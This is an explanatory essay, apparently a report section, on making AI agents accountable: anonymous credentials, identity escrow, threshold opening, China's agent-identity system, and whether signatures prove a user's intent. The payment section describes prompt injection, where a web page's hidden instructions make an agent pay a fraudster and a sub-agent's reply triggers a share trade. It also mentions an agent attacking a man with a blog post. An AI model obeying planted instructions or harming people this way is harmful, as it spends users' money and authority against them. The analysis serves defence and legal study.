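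Large platforms may be the first to take on the role. In June 2026 Cloudflare announced that it was developing Private Access Control Tokens, or PACT, with the makers of Firefox, Chrome and Edge. MoLE grew out of this effort. A site with an established relationship to a user would issue anonymous tokens, which the user's browser could present elsewhere (Tarre, 2026, *Cloudflare & browser rivals back privacy token standard*). A shop where Ana has an account could in effect vouch for her at the clinic without either learning about her dealings with the other. According to TechSpot (2026), PACT addresses whether a site should welcome the traffic, which is a broader question than whether a human sent it. PACT was not yet live at the end of July (Manic, 2026, *Cloudflare's PACT Is Not Live Yet*).

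Anonymous tokens are already used on a large scale. An older system called Privacy Pass lets a client show that it has passed an earlier check, such as a puzzle meant to exclude bots. Cloudflare handles billions of its tokens a day, mainly for services that hide users' network addresses. But each token works only once, and a site cannot cancel a misbehaving client's unused tokens. The newer designs are meant to fix this.

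Cloudflare describes the political problem as "decentralized, anonymous, accountable — pick two". If anyone can enter anonymously and no institution sets rules, a blocked client can return under a new identity. Anchors make anonymous clients more accountable by adding such an institution, which can then abuse its position. Cloudflare warns that a system built to prove that someone solved a puzzle could later require them to own an approved device or have an account with Apple or Google. It proposes to stop if people can no longer reach the web with a device, browser and operating system of their own making. This test is useful, but each site chooses which anchors to accept, and the cryptography doesn't force sites to apply the test.

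### Stopping an abuser without recognising it

Rescorla and Barnes acknowledge that anonymity makes abuse harder to manage. Patterns that emerge only across many requests, such as trying stolen passwords on one account after another, become harder to detect. Two agents that use different sites can also share their allowances. If Ben's agent needs only the clinic and Carla's needs only a shop, each can borrow the other's endorsement and make 200 requests to the site it needs.

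Cheap registration is a more serious weakness. Schlesinger and colleagues put the attacker's total access at X × E, where X is the number of requests allowed before a site cuts off a credential and E is the number of endorsements the attacker holds. With 50 endorsements and a limit of 100 requests, an attacker can make 5,000 requests to the clinic each week. If registration costs $1, the attacker spends $50. If it costs $100, the attacker spends $5,000, which would deter many attackers, but the $100 fee would also exclude many people like Ana. An anchor could instead rely on something people already have and cannot easily multiply, such as a long-standing account with a shop.

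Advocates can reply that anchors can vet clients and refuse them, and that a site can stop accepting an anchor that vets badly, which gives anchors a reason to be careful. The site also keeps some control without block lists. It never learns which agent is misbehaving, but it can refuse to replace the credential the agent just used. It can also deduct more uses for suspicious requests. If the clinic deducts 20 uses for every failed login, an agent with a limit of 100 runs out after five failures.

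The site has to notice the abuse while it is handling a request. If the clinic discovers a month later that an agent copied its patient forum and sold the contents, it cannot tell which credential was involved. The penalty is also temporary, because under Rescorla and Barnes's rules an agent can redeem the same endorsement again in the next period, when its nullifier changes. Longer periods would extend the penalty, but they would also make honest agents that ran out of requests wait longer.

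The anchor can refuse clients, but the clinic cannot tell it which customer to expel, because the clinic does not know which one was responsible. Schlesinger and colleagues intend to add a way to measure how much abuse comes from each anchor's clients, but have not yet specified one. An anchor might learn from this measure that its vetting is too lax, but it would still have to find the culprits by other means.

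Anonymous credentials therefore work best against harm that comes from volume, such as overloading a server or copying an entire site. They are much weaker against a single serious act. The agent that attacked Scott Shambaugh needed only one post, so a limit of 100 would not have helped him. He wanted to find the person responsible, which would require a name or a way to recover one.

### Why this is not deniability

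Unlike OTR, an anonymous credential keeps the clinic from knowing whose agent wrote to it, so Ana has nothing to deny unless someone first connects her with the request. She loses this protection if she types her name into the request.

The clinic could show a judge the proof in step 2 as evidence that some endorsed agent had asked for a credential. But the tokens in steps 4 and 5 use a form of MAC, as Cloudflare explains, so whoever checks them has the same private key as whoever issued them. The clinic could therefore have issued itself a credential and invented the later requests. This makes the requests deniable in a limited sense, but only as a side effect of a method chosen for efficiency. A version that anyone could check would remove this deniability and could leave Ana just as anonymous.

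### Agents that act for a verified human

A personhood credential shows that its holder is a real person without revealing who they are, and each person is meant to have only one. If an anchor endorsed only people with such a credential, and only once each, E in the attacker's formula would be 1 for every person, so someone who ran fifty agents would have to divide one allowance among them.

Schlesinger and colleagues explain how an agent could rely on its user's standing, though they do not require anchors to check for personhood. The agent presents a credential on the user's behalf, and the site treats the request as if the user had made it. If the agent breaks the site's rules, the site reduces what that credential allows, so the user bears the consequences without the site ever learning who they are.

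This gives Ana a reason to supervise her agent even though nobody can trace it to her. If the agent makes too many requests, she may be unable to use the clinic's website herself. But the clinic cannot tell an anonymous person what went wrong, so her own software would have to do it.

The credential also does not show whether Ana or her agent is using the site. A site that sells advertising or runs a vote might want a person to be present, but it would learn only that a person is behind the request. Schlesinger and colleagues offer the alternative of separate anchors and credentials for agents. This would let sites distinguish agents from people, but it would also let a site refuse all agents.

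People could also rent out their credentials. An attacker who wanted to send the clinic 5,000 requests a week would need to rent credentials from fifty people, so the protection would depend on how much people charged and how much they valued their own access to the sites.

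## The case for identities that only a legal process can reveal

Anonymous credentials would not help someone like Scott Shambaugh find the person behind an agent. Advocates of the fourth position want to give such people a remedy without naming principals to everyone else. They would bind every agent to a verified person or organisation, hide that principal's identity from counterparties and platforms, and let a legal authority obtain the name when the law allows.

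The case for this arrangement is that the name is rarely needed. Most of the time, the clinic only needs assurance that somebody will answer for serious harm. Collecting every patient's name in case of a dispute would expose all of them to leaks and profiling for the sake of a few claims. He and colleagues therefore distinguish linking an agent to a principal from disclosing who the principal is. They hold that only attribution leads to a legal remedy, so a system in which nobody could trace an agent would provide "immunity" rather than accountability.

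They also argue that regulators leave designers little choice, because no major jurisdiction permits large-scale untraceable financial or contractual activity, apart from cash. Their examples include the identity checks that banks must carry out and the EU's Data Retention Directive, which made phone and internet companies keep records of their customers' communications. The directive is a weak example because the EU's Court of Justice struck it down in 2014 as a disproportionate interference with privacy. The banking rules are a better example, but because they concern money, they are a better argument for tracing Ana's deposit than for tracing her medical question.

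### Group signatures, identity escrow and threshold opening

Cryptographers have worked on this problem for four decades. David Chaum argued in 1985 that transaction systems could prevent abuse without identifying the people who used them. One of the main tools to come out of this research is the group signature, which lets any member of a group sign on the group's behalf and lets an opening authority find out which member it was. In a common design, it works like this:

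1. **Joining.** A group manager, perhaps a registry of agents, checks who Ana is and gives her agent a secret membership certificate.
2. **Signing.** The agent encrypts Ana's membership number with the opening authority's public key. It attaches the result to its message, with a zero-knowledge proof that the encrypted number belongs to a valid certificate that the agent holds.
3. **Checking.** The clinic checks the proof with a single public key for the whole group. It learns that some member signed this text and that the authority could find out which one.
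4. **Opening.** If a court orders it, the authority decrypts the number, and the registry looks up Ana's name.

Without the proof in the second step, the agent could encrypt a random number, or Ben's number, and nobody would notice until the authority opened the signature. The encryption gives a different result each time, so the clinic can't tell that two signatures came from the same member. A ring signature hides the signer in a similar way, but nobody has a key that opens it.

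An opening authority could abuse its power by naming the wrong person. Stronger schemes make the authority prove that it decrypted the number correctly, and they hide each member's signing key from the group manager. Neither the authority nor the manager can then blame Ana for a message that her agent didn't sign. Cryptographers call this property non-frameability.

In identity escrow, a third party called the escrow agent can reveal a hidden identity under stated conditions. Joe Kilian and Erez Petrank named it in 1998. Group signatures are one form of it, used for signed messages, but it can also work for logging in. Ana's agent would convince the clinic, during a live session, that the escrow agent could identify Ana. The escrow agent would act only if someone had grounds to ask for her name.

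A single opening authority can look up anyone it likes. Threshold opening reduces this risk by dividing the authority's secret key among *n* parties so that any *k* of them can use it together and fewer cannot. Suppose the secret is the number 5 and the threshold is three parties out of five. Whoever sets up the scheme chooses a curve that starts at the secret, such as

f(x) = 5 + 3x + 2x²

and gives the five parties its values at x = 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5, which are 10, 19, 32, 49 and 70. Three points determine a curve of this type, so any three parties can work out where it starts. For the first three, the calculation is 3 × 10 − 3 × 19 + 32 = 5. Two parties can draw many curves through their two points, with different starting values. Real systems do this arithmetic with remainders, as in Diffie-Hellman key exchange, so that two shares reveal nothing at all about the secret. They can also let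 each party apply its share directly to the encrypted name and then combine the results, which means that nobody ever has to assemble the full key.

The scheme still works if two of the five parties are offline, and it still protects Ana if two are corrupt. In 2006, Köpsell, Wendolsky and Federrath combined a threshold with group signatures so that law enforcement could trace anonymous internet use. Of the earlier systems, He and colleagues consider this one the closest to their own, because the parties who help with a trace do not learn the name.

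### China's national agent-identity layer

The system that He and colleagues describe divides information between two Chinese government bodies, rather than using group signatures or a threshold. The researchers call this "split-knowledge binding". The Ministry of Public Security, which runs China's police, knows who the principal is but not which agents they have, while the State Information Center, a public institution under the state planning agency, knows the agents but not the principal's name.

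Their paper is an insider account. Yifan He is the founder and chief executive of Red Date Technology, which helped develop the platform and owns shares in the joint venture that operates it. His three co-authors work for the State Information Center, the national internet registry CNNIC, and the state service that holds data on registered organisations. The system is closed, so outsiders cannot reproduce it and must rely largely on this description. The authors acknowledge all this and openly discuss many of the design's weaknesses.

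The identity half comes from an existing service for people. Wang (2025) reported in *New measure to ensure online safety* that China adopted a regulation in May 2025 letting users obtain an "internet code" of letters and digits, without "plaintext information about one's identity". The service moved from a pilot to general use that July, and by then people had downloaded its app more than 16 million times, according to TechNode's *China rolls out national online ID card platform* (2025).

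Suppose Ana and the clinic are in China. She opens the State Information Center's app, which sends her to the police ministry's app. The ministry verifies her identity, including by scanning her face, and confirms to the Center that she is a real person. It also sends the Center a pairwise reference, a number that stands for Ana only in her dealings with the Center. If she used the ministry's service to log in to a shop, the shop would receive a different number, so the shop and the Center could not match their records by comparing references. The Center then gives Ana a digital identifier without learning her name.

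Ana does this once. Then, for each agent, she installs the Center's connector on her computer or phone, and the agent generates a key pair. The Center registers the public key and issues a credential linking it to her identifier. CNNIC gives the agent a public address that looks like an email address. If the principal is a company, the organisation registry takes the ministry's place.

When the agent calls the clinic's booking service, it uses its credential to generate a fresh proof, called a verifiable presentation. The clinic learns that the agent belongs to a verified principal, along with any other facts the agent chooses to show, but does not receive Ana's name, her personal identifier or the pairwise reference. It keeps the presentation as evidence.

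Suppose the clinic later accuses the agent of copying other patients' records. The clinic gives the evidence to a legal authority, which orders the Center to hand over the pairwise reference for that agent. The authority takes the reference to the police ministry's service, which supplies Ana's name, so only the authority ever has the information to connect the agent to Ana.

| Party | What it holds | What it lacks |
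|---|---|---|
| Police ministry's service | Ana's name and the pairwise reference | Her agents and what they do |
| State Information Center | The pairwise reference, Ana's identifier, and her agents' keys and addresses | Her name |
| CNNIC | The agent's address and public key | Any link to Ana |
| The clinic | The agent's address and a record of its calls | Her name and the pairwise reference |
| Legal authority, after a trace | The agent's address, the pairwise reference and Ana's name | |

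He and his colleagues scheduled the public launch for the third quarter of 2026. By early December, no announcement or usage figures had surfaced, though the operators may have opened the system without publicity. He and his colleagues promise that a later version of the paper will report how many agents people have registered, how much misuse occurred and how often authorities traced someone, although rules on government data may reduce some figures to ranges. They also commit not to treat zero traces as a success, because that could equally mean that few people were using the system.

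Other Chinese launches are easy to mistake for this one. 第一财经's *给“AI”发身份证！国内首个智能体互联标准体系发布* (2026) reported in July that agents in key industries had received more than 2,000 identity codes under a new set of national standards. IT168's *阿里云联合中国互联网络信息中心推出国内首个智能体可信基础设施平台* (2026) reported that CNNIC and Alibaba Cloud introduced a platform in October that ties an agent's identity to the domain name system and keeps a tamper-evident log of registrations. Alibaba Cloud's *My agents* explains that a person must pass an identity check and control a domain to register an agent there. 崔 (2026), in *智能互联网让智能体既“连得通”又“信得过”*, described another agent registration platform, announced at a conference in Wuzhen on 4 November, but did not name its operator. None of these accounts mentions a division of knowledge between the police ministry and the State Information Center, so they are not evidence that such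 a division works in practice.

### Choosing which actions leave a record

A trace is possible only if the clinic has a record to start from. The set of actions that leave such a record, called the accountability surface, therefore determines how much a legal process can trace. Suppose Ana's agent connects to the clinic once, makes three calls (an enquiry, a booking and a payment) and sends 20 messages during those calls.

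| Level | Records the clinic keeps | What they establish | What the clinic can link |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | Nothing about which agent it was | Nothing, unless the agent gives itself away |
| Per session | 1 presentation | This agent connected at this time | The agent's visits on different days |
| Per call | 3 presentations | This agent made these three calls | Every call, with its time and purpose |
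| Per message | 20 signed messages | This agent's key signed these exact words | Everything the agent wrote |

If the clinic keeps one record per session, it can show that the agent visited but not that it made the payment. If it keeps one per call, it can also show which calls the agent made, though perhaps not the wording of each message. Signatures on every message prove the wording but leave Ana with no deniability.

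China's system keeps a record of each call, but only at services that require accountability. Other services can accept an agent without asking it to present anything. He and colleagues had not settled whether agents would also sign individual messages. Ana might want her agent to leave no record when it asks about opening hours and to sign when it pays, but the service decides what to demand. The service is harmed little by her loss of privacy, so it has a reason to ask for more evidence than it needs.

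With a group signature, Ana's agent could sign every message in a way that let an authority identify the signer but kept the clinic from linking any two messages. The paper describes linkability within a service as inherent in checking an agent's identity on every call, but it results from the paper's own design, which gives each agent one public address that stays the same everywhere. Group signatures would make administration harder, because a service needs a stable address to reach an agent, and cancelling one member's right to sign is difficult when no signature reveals which member made it.

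A stable address, like any lasting identifier, also lets services that pool their records build a profile that may identify Ana. He and colleagues concede this, but reply that the profile would cover only that agent's activity, because services never see the personal identifier that connects it to Ana's other agents. She could limit what the profile reveals by using one agent for her health and another for her job search.

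### Two agencies of one state

The most serious objection is that the Chinese state controls both agencies. He and colleagues agree that a government with the power to compel both can identify anyone, and that no technical control would block an improper order. They claim only that the split makes identification harder and more visible. A dishonest official or a thief at one agency gets half of what they need, whereas a single database would give them everything. An authority has to approach two organisations, and each can keep a log of what it disclosed.

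The two-agency arrangement protects against thieves, but it offers less protection against the state than it might seem to, because the ministry that holds the names also runs the police. In a criminal investigation, the investigators may work for one of the two bodies meant to check them, which would leave the State Information Center as the only outside obstacle.

The logs don't provide much of a check either. The Center's log shows which agent's reference it surrendered, and the ministry's log shows which reference it resolved. An inspector who compared the two could reconstruct every trace, but would also become another party able to connect agents with names. No one has that power at present, so no one can audit a trace from beginning to end. The authors accept that privacy and auditing conflict here. Each agency could partly remedy this by publishing monthly totals. If the ministry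 resolved 900 of the Center's references in a month when the Center surrendered only 400, the totals would show that something was wrong without exposing any names.

Ana would not find out either, because the system doesn't notify people when an authority identifies them. According to the paper, neither agency would know that it had helped to identify a person, since each handles only a reference. That seems untrue of the police ministry's service, which has to look up the name to supply it.

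Security researchers led by Harold Abelson made the best-known outside case against systems of this general kind in reports published in 1997 and 2015. The reports were about government access to encrypted data, and they warned that such access creates an attractive target for attackers, makes systems more complex, and sets a precedent that other governments will follow. In reply, He and colleagues say that there is no single database to steal, which meets much of the first objection. They claim to have only partly met the second, because dividing information between institutions avoids new cryptography but still adds procedures that can fail. They offer no technical answer to the third.

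The precedent matters because the scope of tracing can grow. An authority that starts with serious crime may move on to administrative offences, civil disputes and eventually routine surveillance, all using the same infrastructure. The proposed safeguards are an independent oversight body with enforcement powers, legal powers that expire unless legislators renew them, and published statistics on traces. These are sensible, but they are presented as reforms the system still needs.

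The government can also use the system to block agents. If the Center revokes Ana's credentials, any service that requires accountability will reject her agents at their next call. The Center is supposed to do this only at the formal request of an authorised agency, but it is technically able to act alone. He and colleagues had not established which agencies could make such requests, whether Ana could appeal, or whether anyone would publish the numbers. This power may affect more people than tracing does, since an official can use it without learning anybody's name.

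### When a trace finds the wrong person, or nobody asks for one

Even a lawful trace can lead to someone who is not responsible. A fraudster could pay a student to pass the face check and then run agents in the student's name. Black markets in verified accounts have formed around earlier real-name systems, and He and colleagues expect the same here. Their design makes the problem worse in one respect, because the ministry verifies each person only once, so one recruit is enough for any number of agents. They reply that reaching the real culprit may take a further investigation, which is true of straw owners in general. But the Center can see that all of a person's agents share one reference, so it could question a student who suddenly registers 400 of them. The same ability lets it build a profile of everything Ana's agents are registered to do, and a single further disclosure would connect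 that profile to her name.

Sub-agents cause a different kind of error. If Ana's agent creates helpers that run through the same connector, they share its key. Suppose one helper searches for clinics, another handles payments, and one of them pays twice. The evidence leads correctly to Ana, but it can't show which helper made the mistake. This may not matter for a claim against Ana, but it matters more if she wants to blame the company that supplied the payment helper. The paper lists this as a limitation. Giving each helper its own connector and key would fix it, but each helper would then need a separate registration.

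Victims, whom the system is meant to help, may find it hard to use because they cannot discover who is behind an agent without persuading an authority to order a trace. He and colleagues argue that privacy requires this, since any route open to victims would also be open to data brokers and hostile platforms. That is a fair reply, but it makes the system's value to victims depend on how readily authorities act. Police might trace an agent that stole patient records, but they are unlikely to do so for a 200-euro deposit. The clinic would therefore probably insist on a name at booking, and Ana would lose the anonymity the system was built to provide. Shambaugh's case falls somewhere between the two, since an insulting blog post may not break any law.

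A service that has been harmed also can't protect itself by banning the principal. If the clinic blocks one of Ana's agents, she can register another that the clinic won't recognise as hers. Only the Center can cut off all her agents at once.

Finally, the system may not remain optional. No Chinese law requires anyone to register an agent with it, and He and colleagues rely on this to answer the charge that they have built state surveillance with a privacy-friendly surface. But they also observe that the pressure to register will grow with the number of services that demand a presentation. If every clinic, bank and shop in Ana's city demands one, she can refuse only by doing without an agent. People whose faces the ministry's software fails to recognise would have no choice but to do without one, and such software has made more errors for some demographic groups than for others. He and colleagues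 say that a legal mandate would require reassessing whether the system is justified. Near-universal demand from businesses would seem to require this too, since it would affect Ana in much the same way.

### Whom does the user have most reason to fear?

He and colleagues compare three kinds of design by asking whether the principal faces a greater threat from private companies or the state. They favour escrow with the state if companies are the greater threat, because it keeps names away from the parties most likely to exploit them. If the state is the greater threat, they favour credentials that users hold and disclose as they choose, as with the EU's planned digital identity wallet. Threshold designs offer the best protection against abuse by any one party.

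User-held credentials limit accountability because Ana can decline to show her name, and someone who has used an agent for fraud certainly will. An agent that makes thousands of decisions a day also can't stop to ask her about each disclosure. He and colleagues add that the European wallet may protect people from governments less well than its rules suggest. EU law forbids the issuer of a credential to track how people use it without their permission. But in the formats chosen for the wallet, the issuer's signature on a credential is the same each time the user shows it. If the clinic passed that signature to the government office that issued Ana's credential, the office could recognise it and learn where she had been. He and colleagues built a rival system, but the technical weakness they describe is specific, and credentials that produce a fresh proof each time would remove it.

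The paper concedes that a threshold design would resist abuse better than its own, and objects mainly on practical grounds. Institutions would have to manage and replace key shares across a whole country, and a legitimate trace would fail if too few of them responded. But such failures are less likely with a threshold than with a two-agency split. Suppose each institution independently has a 10 per cent chance of being corrupt. The chance that both agencies in a two-agency split are corrupt is 1 per cent, and the chance that at least three institutions out of five are corrupt is about 0.9 per cent, so the protection is nearly equal. If each institution also has an independent 10 per cent chance of being unavailable when a court needs it, the two-agency split fails 19 per cent of the time, because it needs both agencies, while the three-of-five scheme fails only about 0.9 per cent of the time.

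These figures hold only if the institutions act independently, which is doubtful if one government appoints them all. He and his colleagues expect that one government would, and conclude that a threshold scheme's independence depends on its institutions, as it does in their own scheme. But a threshold allows more choice about who takes part, so it can require the consent of a body outside the state, which a split between two state agencies cannot. If a court, the police, a privacy regulator, a bar association and a patients' group each held one share, and the threshold were four, the three public bodies could not identify Ana without persuading at least one of the other two.

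A single national design also has to serve people who fear different parties, and the same person may fear different parties in different situations. State escrow protects Ana well if she wants to hide a knee operation from insurers and advertisers. But if she is seeking treatment for addiction in a country that prosecutes drug users, the police are a greater danger to her than advertisers, and escrow gives the police a way to find her.

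For that reason, He and colleagues support escrow only where courts credibly restrain the authority that does the tracing. Where courts do not, their advice is "do not deploy escrow here". They decline to say whether China meets this condition because the answer requires legal analysis beyond their expertise. This leaves open the most important question about their system, which they were not well placed to answer because they were employed by its operators.

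The same condition also matters across borders. If Ana's agent is registered in a country with independent courts and deals with a business in a country without them, the authors think her government should refuse foreign requests for her name unless they meet its own legal standards. Businesses abroad would then have less reason to accept her agent's credential, since they could not count on finding her. The authors predict that the market for agents will split along these lines, which can be tested by looking at agreements between countries to recognise each other's agent identities. So far there is little basis for such agreements. SESEC's *China will Accelerate Agentic AI Standardization* (2026), a report by an office that follows Chinese standards for European standards bodies, notes that there is no international consensus on how to manage agents' identities, and that China is developing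 its own standards to fill the gap.

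## Does a signature show that the user meant the action?

Even if a court can trace an agent to its user, the user can reply that she never wanted what the agent did. Suppose Ana signs a grant that lets her agent pay a deposit of up to 250 euros, before Friday, to any clinic in her city. She has in mind the knee clinic that her doctor recommended, but on Wednesday the agent pays a non-refundable deposit of 240 euros to a similarly named clinic in the same city. Every signature verifies and the payment is within the limits Ana signed, even though it went to the wrong clinic.

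The signature in Ana's records establishes only that a particular key signed the payment. To conclude that her agent made the payment, a judge also needs evidence that nobody else could use the key. To conclude that Ana intended to pay this clinic, the judge needs evidence about Ana herself.

Surapani and colleagues use the term "key-holder non-repudiation" for proof that a particular key was used to sign, which they consider reliably achievable. "Intent non-repudiation" would prove that a person understood and intended the specific effect, and they consider this an open problem. Between Ana's request and the payment, a language model made a series of probabilistic choices that left no cryptographic record. Surapani and colleagues conclude that more cryptography cannot provide the missing proof of intent.

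The checks show that Ana's grant allows the 240-euro payment. They don't show that she would accept it, because the grant covers every clinic in the city and she would accept payments to only one. The practical questions are how many of the payments a grant allows the user would not accept, and who should bear the cost when an agent makes one of them.

### The law often attributes the act without asking about intent

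Contract law doesn't usually require Ana to have known about the booking. The Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* notes that 49 US states have adopted the Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which lets software agents form contracts. The Massachusetts version, in the Legislature's *Automated transactions; contracts*, allows this "even if no individual was aware of or reviewed" what the agents did. The British law firm Cripps similarly treats an AI system as an instrument whose user has to honour the terms it accepts.

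A US appeals court took a similar view in Amazon's case against Perplexity. According to the law firm Ballard Spahr (2026), the court described the shopping agent as "a tool, not a person, for statutory purposes" and found that the user, rather than Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's servers. An earlier ruling in the case had treated Perplexity as a separate visitor that needed its own permission. JOLT Digest, a Harvard law publication, compares such a visitor to a friend whom the user sends to shop. The appeals court relied partly on the agent's working through the user's own device, so its reasoning may not apply to an agent like Ana's, which runs on a company's servers. The court was also interpreting laws on computer access, not deciding who owes money for a purchase.

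*How to Count AIs* treats finding the responsible human as a necessary first step in a dispute over liability, after which the law may still hold nobody liable. In payment law, the question is whether the payer authorised the payment, and the answer depends on how the payment came to be signed without the payer intending it.

### A thief copies the key

Suppose a thief copies the private key of Ana's agent and signs a 240-euro payment to an accomplice. The signature proves that someone with the key signed the payment, but neither Ana nor her agent did.

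As a consumer, she would probably get her money back. EU law treats a payment without the payer's consent as unauthorised, and the European Banking Authority says that if a customer denies a payment, the provider has to prove it authenticated the payment. Even that may not be enough, because under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, a record that someone used a payment instrument does not necessarily prove that the payer authorised the payment. The UK has similar rules. Coyle (2026) explains in *When Artificial Intelligence Buys the Wrong Thing* that the provider must refund an unauthorised payment unless it can show fraud or gross negligence by the customer.

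A business in the United States could fare worse than Ana. Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026), a law firm's guide, explains that a bank and its customer can agree on a commercially reasonable security procedure for commercial payments. If the bank follows it in good faith, the customer generally has to bear the loss even if nobody authorised the payment. If the procedure is a signature check, a company whose key is stolen could lose the whole amount.

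### A web page misleads the agent

Now suppose the agent reads a page comparing clinics. The page contains hidden instructions to pay the deposit to a fraudster's clinic, and the agent follows them. This time the right agent made the payment and signed it with the right key, but Ana did not intend it.

Surapani and colleagues describe such an attack as borrowing authority. Ana allowed her agent to read the page, not to follow instructions on it, but a language model receives both her instructions and the page as text and can confuse the two. The attacker starts the payment, and the agent makes it with Ana's authority. Filters that look for malicious text reduce the risk, but an attacker can keep trying. If a filter stops 97 per cent of attempts and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 50 gets through is 1 − 0.97⁵⁰, or about 78 per cent.

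Ana has less legal protection here than against the thief. Goodwin explains that US law presumes that a consumer authorised a transfer from their account if they gave an agent the credentials to make payments, even if the agent went beyond what they intended. Coyle warns that in the UK a payment by a deceived agent may still count as authorised. British rules do reimburse people whom fraudsters trick into sending money, but they assume that a human was deceived and either took reasonable care or didn't.

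The fraudster ought to pay, but even if Ana could find them, it might be hard to sue them for deceiving a machine. Denmark's tax authority lost a £1.4 billion fraud claim in England because the court found that the authority's automated system had not been misled into paying refunds. *Ctrl+Alt+Deceit*, an account of the case by the law firm Dechert, concludes that companies can sue when their AI systems are deceived, but need to show from the system's design that it relied on the false statement. That is easier to show for a program with a written rule, such as "pay only registered clinics", than for a language model. If the fraudster used hidden text to give the model an order, there may not even be a false statement.

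### The agent makes a mistake within its limits

The wrong-clinic case involved no attack. The agent confused two names, and the signed evidence correctly shows that it acted within its limits. Zhang, Zheng and Yang (2026) argue in *Hallucination as Exploit* that when an agent acts on a screenshot or web page it has misread, the error becomes a failure of authorisation as well as of accuracy. An agent can also read everything correctly and still make a bad choice. Goodwin gives the example of a flight that meets every preference the user stated but leaves only one hour to clear customs and recheck bags.

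Ana's contract with the wrong clinic probably stands, and her bank can probably treat the payment as authorised. She might have a better chance of getting her money back with a credit card. US law lets cardholders dispute charges for goods or services that they did not accept or that were not delivered as agreed, and Goodwin expects merchants to bear most of those losses.

Stanford Law School's *From Fine Print to Machine Code* (2025) reads the US Uniform Electronic Transactions Act as also letting a user reverse a purchase if the agent offered no way to prevent or correct the error, and the Future of Privacy Forum reads it similarly. The enacted wording seems narrower. In the Massachusetts Legislature's *Change or error during transmission of electronic record*, the right covers mistakes that a person makes while using someone else's electronic agent. It would help Ana if she had typed the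 wrong date into the clinic's booking agent, but it doesn't clearly help her when her own agent picks the wrong clinic. The Code of Virginia's *Electronic error; consumer defenses* gives a broader defence to consumers whose computer systems send messages they did not intend, but it is part of a law on transactions in software and data.

That leaves Ana with a claim against the company that provided the agent. Goodwin considers this the least settled part of the law. The outcome would depend on what Ana said, what the agent understood and what records survive. Coyle expects British courts to treat most such errors as poor performance of a service, for which the remedies are a repeat performance or a lower price. Neither remedy recovers a non-refundable deposit. The EU's revised product liability rules cover software, but not purely financial losses like Ana's 240 euros.

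### A sub-agent uses its parent's key

If a helper program signs with the same key as Ana's agent and picks the wrong clinic, the signature cannot show which of the two acted. The same is true of helpers that share a connector in the Chinese system. Because Ana's side supplied the key, it bears the loss unless she or her operator can prove by other means that the helper was at fault.

Separate keys would solve that problem, but not every problem with sub-agents. *Control the Chain, Secure the System* (Kolhe, 2026) describes an attack in which a sub-agent's reply contained a hidden instruction to trade shares, and the parent agent carried it out. Even with separate keys, the trade would carry the parent's genuine signature, although the sub-agent had caused it. A judge would need to see the messages between the two agents to learn who was responsible.

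### The hallucination defence

These uncertainties give principals an excuse. Niki Aimable Niyikiza, a security engineer who founded the software company Tenuo, describes a "hallucination defence", in which someone admits that their agent acted but denies authorising the act and blames the model. The excuse is plausible because models do make such errors, and it is hard to refute from signatures alone. Suppose Ana did want the 240-euro appointment, then found a cheaper one and called the booking her agent's mistake. The signed payment would look the same as if the agent had confused the clinics. Goodwin warns merchants to expect customers who regret a purchase to present it as a dispute over authority or delivery.

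Companies have had little success in denying responsibility for their automated systems. Goryachev, a commentator on AI in business, reports that Air Canada lost a case over about $812 after its chatbot misled a customer. Okta, which sells identity software, reports that courts have rejected the argument that a chatbot is a separate legal entity. So if the clinic's agent tells Ana that her deposit is refundable, the clinic will struggle to blame the model, whether or not the agent signed the promise.

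The defence should work better where the accuser has to prove a state of mind. If an employee's agent emails a client list to a competitor, and the employer has to prove that the employee meant to leak it, the agent's signature is weak evidence. The employee's instructions to the agent, or a payment from the competitor, would be much stronger.

Niyikiza's remedy is a signed "warrant" limited to a particular task. In a discussion with readers, Niyikiza agreed that a warrant is like a signed document, whose signer is responsible for its content. Tenuo makes such warrants, so this is also a sales argument, but it has some force. If Ana's warrant named the clinic that received her money, she could hardly deny authorising the payment, and if no warrant covered the payment, the operator could hardly blame her. But a warrant to pay any clinic in the city up to 250 euros would cover the payment she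 didn't want as well as the one she did.

A dishonest principal could even write a vague warrant on purpose, to keep the excuse available. Courts could prevent this by making principals liable for whatever their warrants allow, but Ana would then also be liable for genuine errors by a model she did not build and cannot inspect. The operator is better placed to reduce those errors.

Signing can harm a user in another way when the model is wrong. If Ana's agent mistakenly tells the clinic that she is addicted to painkillers and the message leaks, the signature proves that her agent wrote it, and many readers will assume she told the agent so. This strengthens the case for leaving such conversations deniable. A signature is still useful for the deposit, as long as nobody treats proof of what the agent did as proof of what Ana wanted.

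### Narrower mandates and fresh approval

If Ana's grant had named her doctor's clinic, the wrong payment would have failed. Narrow grants permit fewer payments that she would reject. But they require her to make more of the decisions herself, and an agent may get stuck when a task needs something she did not foresee.

The security firm RockCyber cites test results that show both effects. Social engineering succeeded in 74.6 per cent of attempts on agents under a permissive policy and in none under a restrictive one. But on harmless tasks, passing ever narrower permissions down a chain of agents reduced completion by as much as 36.3 percentage points. Comparing each pending action with the user's original request lowered completion by only 1.6 points and still reduced unauthorised actions. Such a comparison might have caught the wrong clinic if Ana had mentioned her doctor's recommendation.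 But the comparison depends on interpreting her words, so it gives a judge only an opinion about what she meant.

Asking Ana again just before the payment gives better evidence. Her phone could show the clinic's name and address, the 240 euros and the refund terms, and sign them when she approves. The record would then cover this particular payment rather than a class of payments. Goodwin advises providers to keep a record of what the user reviewed and when, because a voice prompt or a ticked box is not enough.

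An agent that asks about everything saves its user little work, and people who see many requests stop reading them. Goodwin would therefore reserve the extra step for unusual merchants and amounts. Surapani and colleagues suggest that an agent that has read untrusted content, such as a stranger's web page, should need new authorisation before it changes anything. This would catch the fraudster's hidden text even if the amount were ordinary, but an agent that shops on the open web reads untrusted pages routinely, so it would need to ask often.

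Ana's approval also proves only that she accepted what the screen showed. If the agent wrote the summary on that screen, it could repeat its own mistake there, so she should approve on a trusted surface like AP2's, filled in from the clinic's signed offer. If the two clinics' names differ by one word, Ana may tap "approve" without noticing. She would then have consented while mistaken about who received the money, and a court would have more reason to hold her to the payment.

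### Proofs that a request satisfied a policy

Llambí-Morillas and Fernández-Fernández propose another remedy, a zero-knowledge proof of policy compliance, which can keep Ana's diagnosis private. The proof shows that a relation R(x, w) equals 1, where x is public data and w is private data. The public data include the agent's identifier, hashes of the request and its circumstances, a label for the policy, a one-time number and the time. The private data include the agent's secret key and the details behind the hashes. R equals 1 only if the key matches the identifier, the details match the hashes, and the request satisfies the policy.

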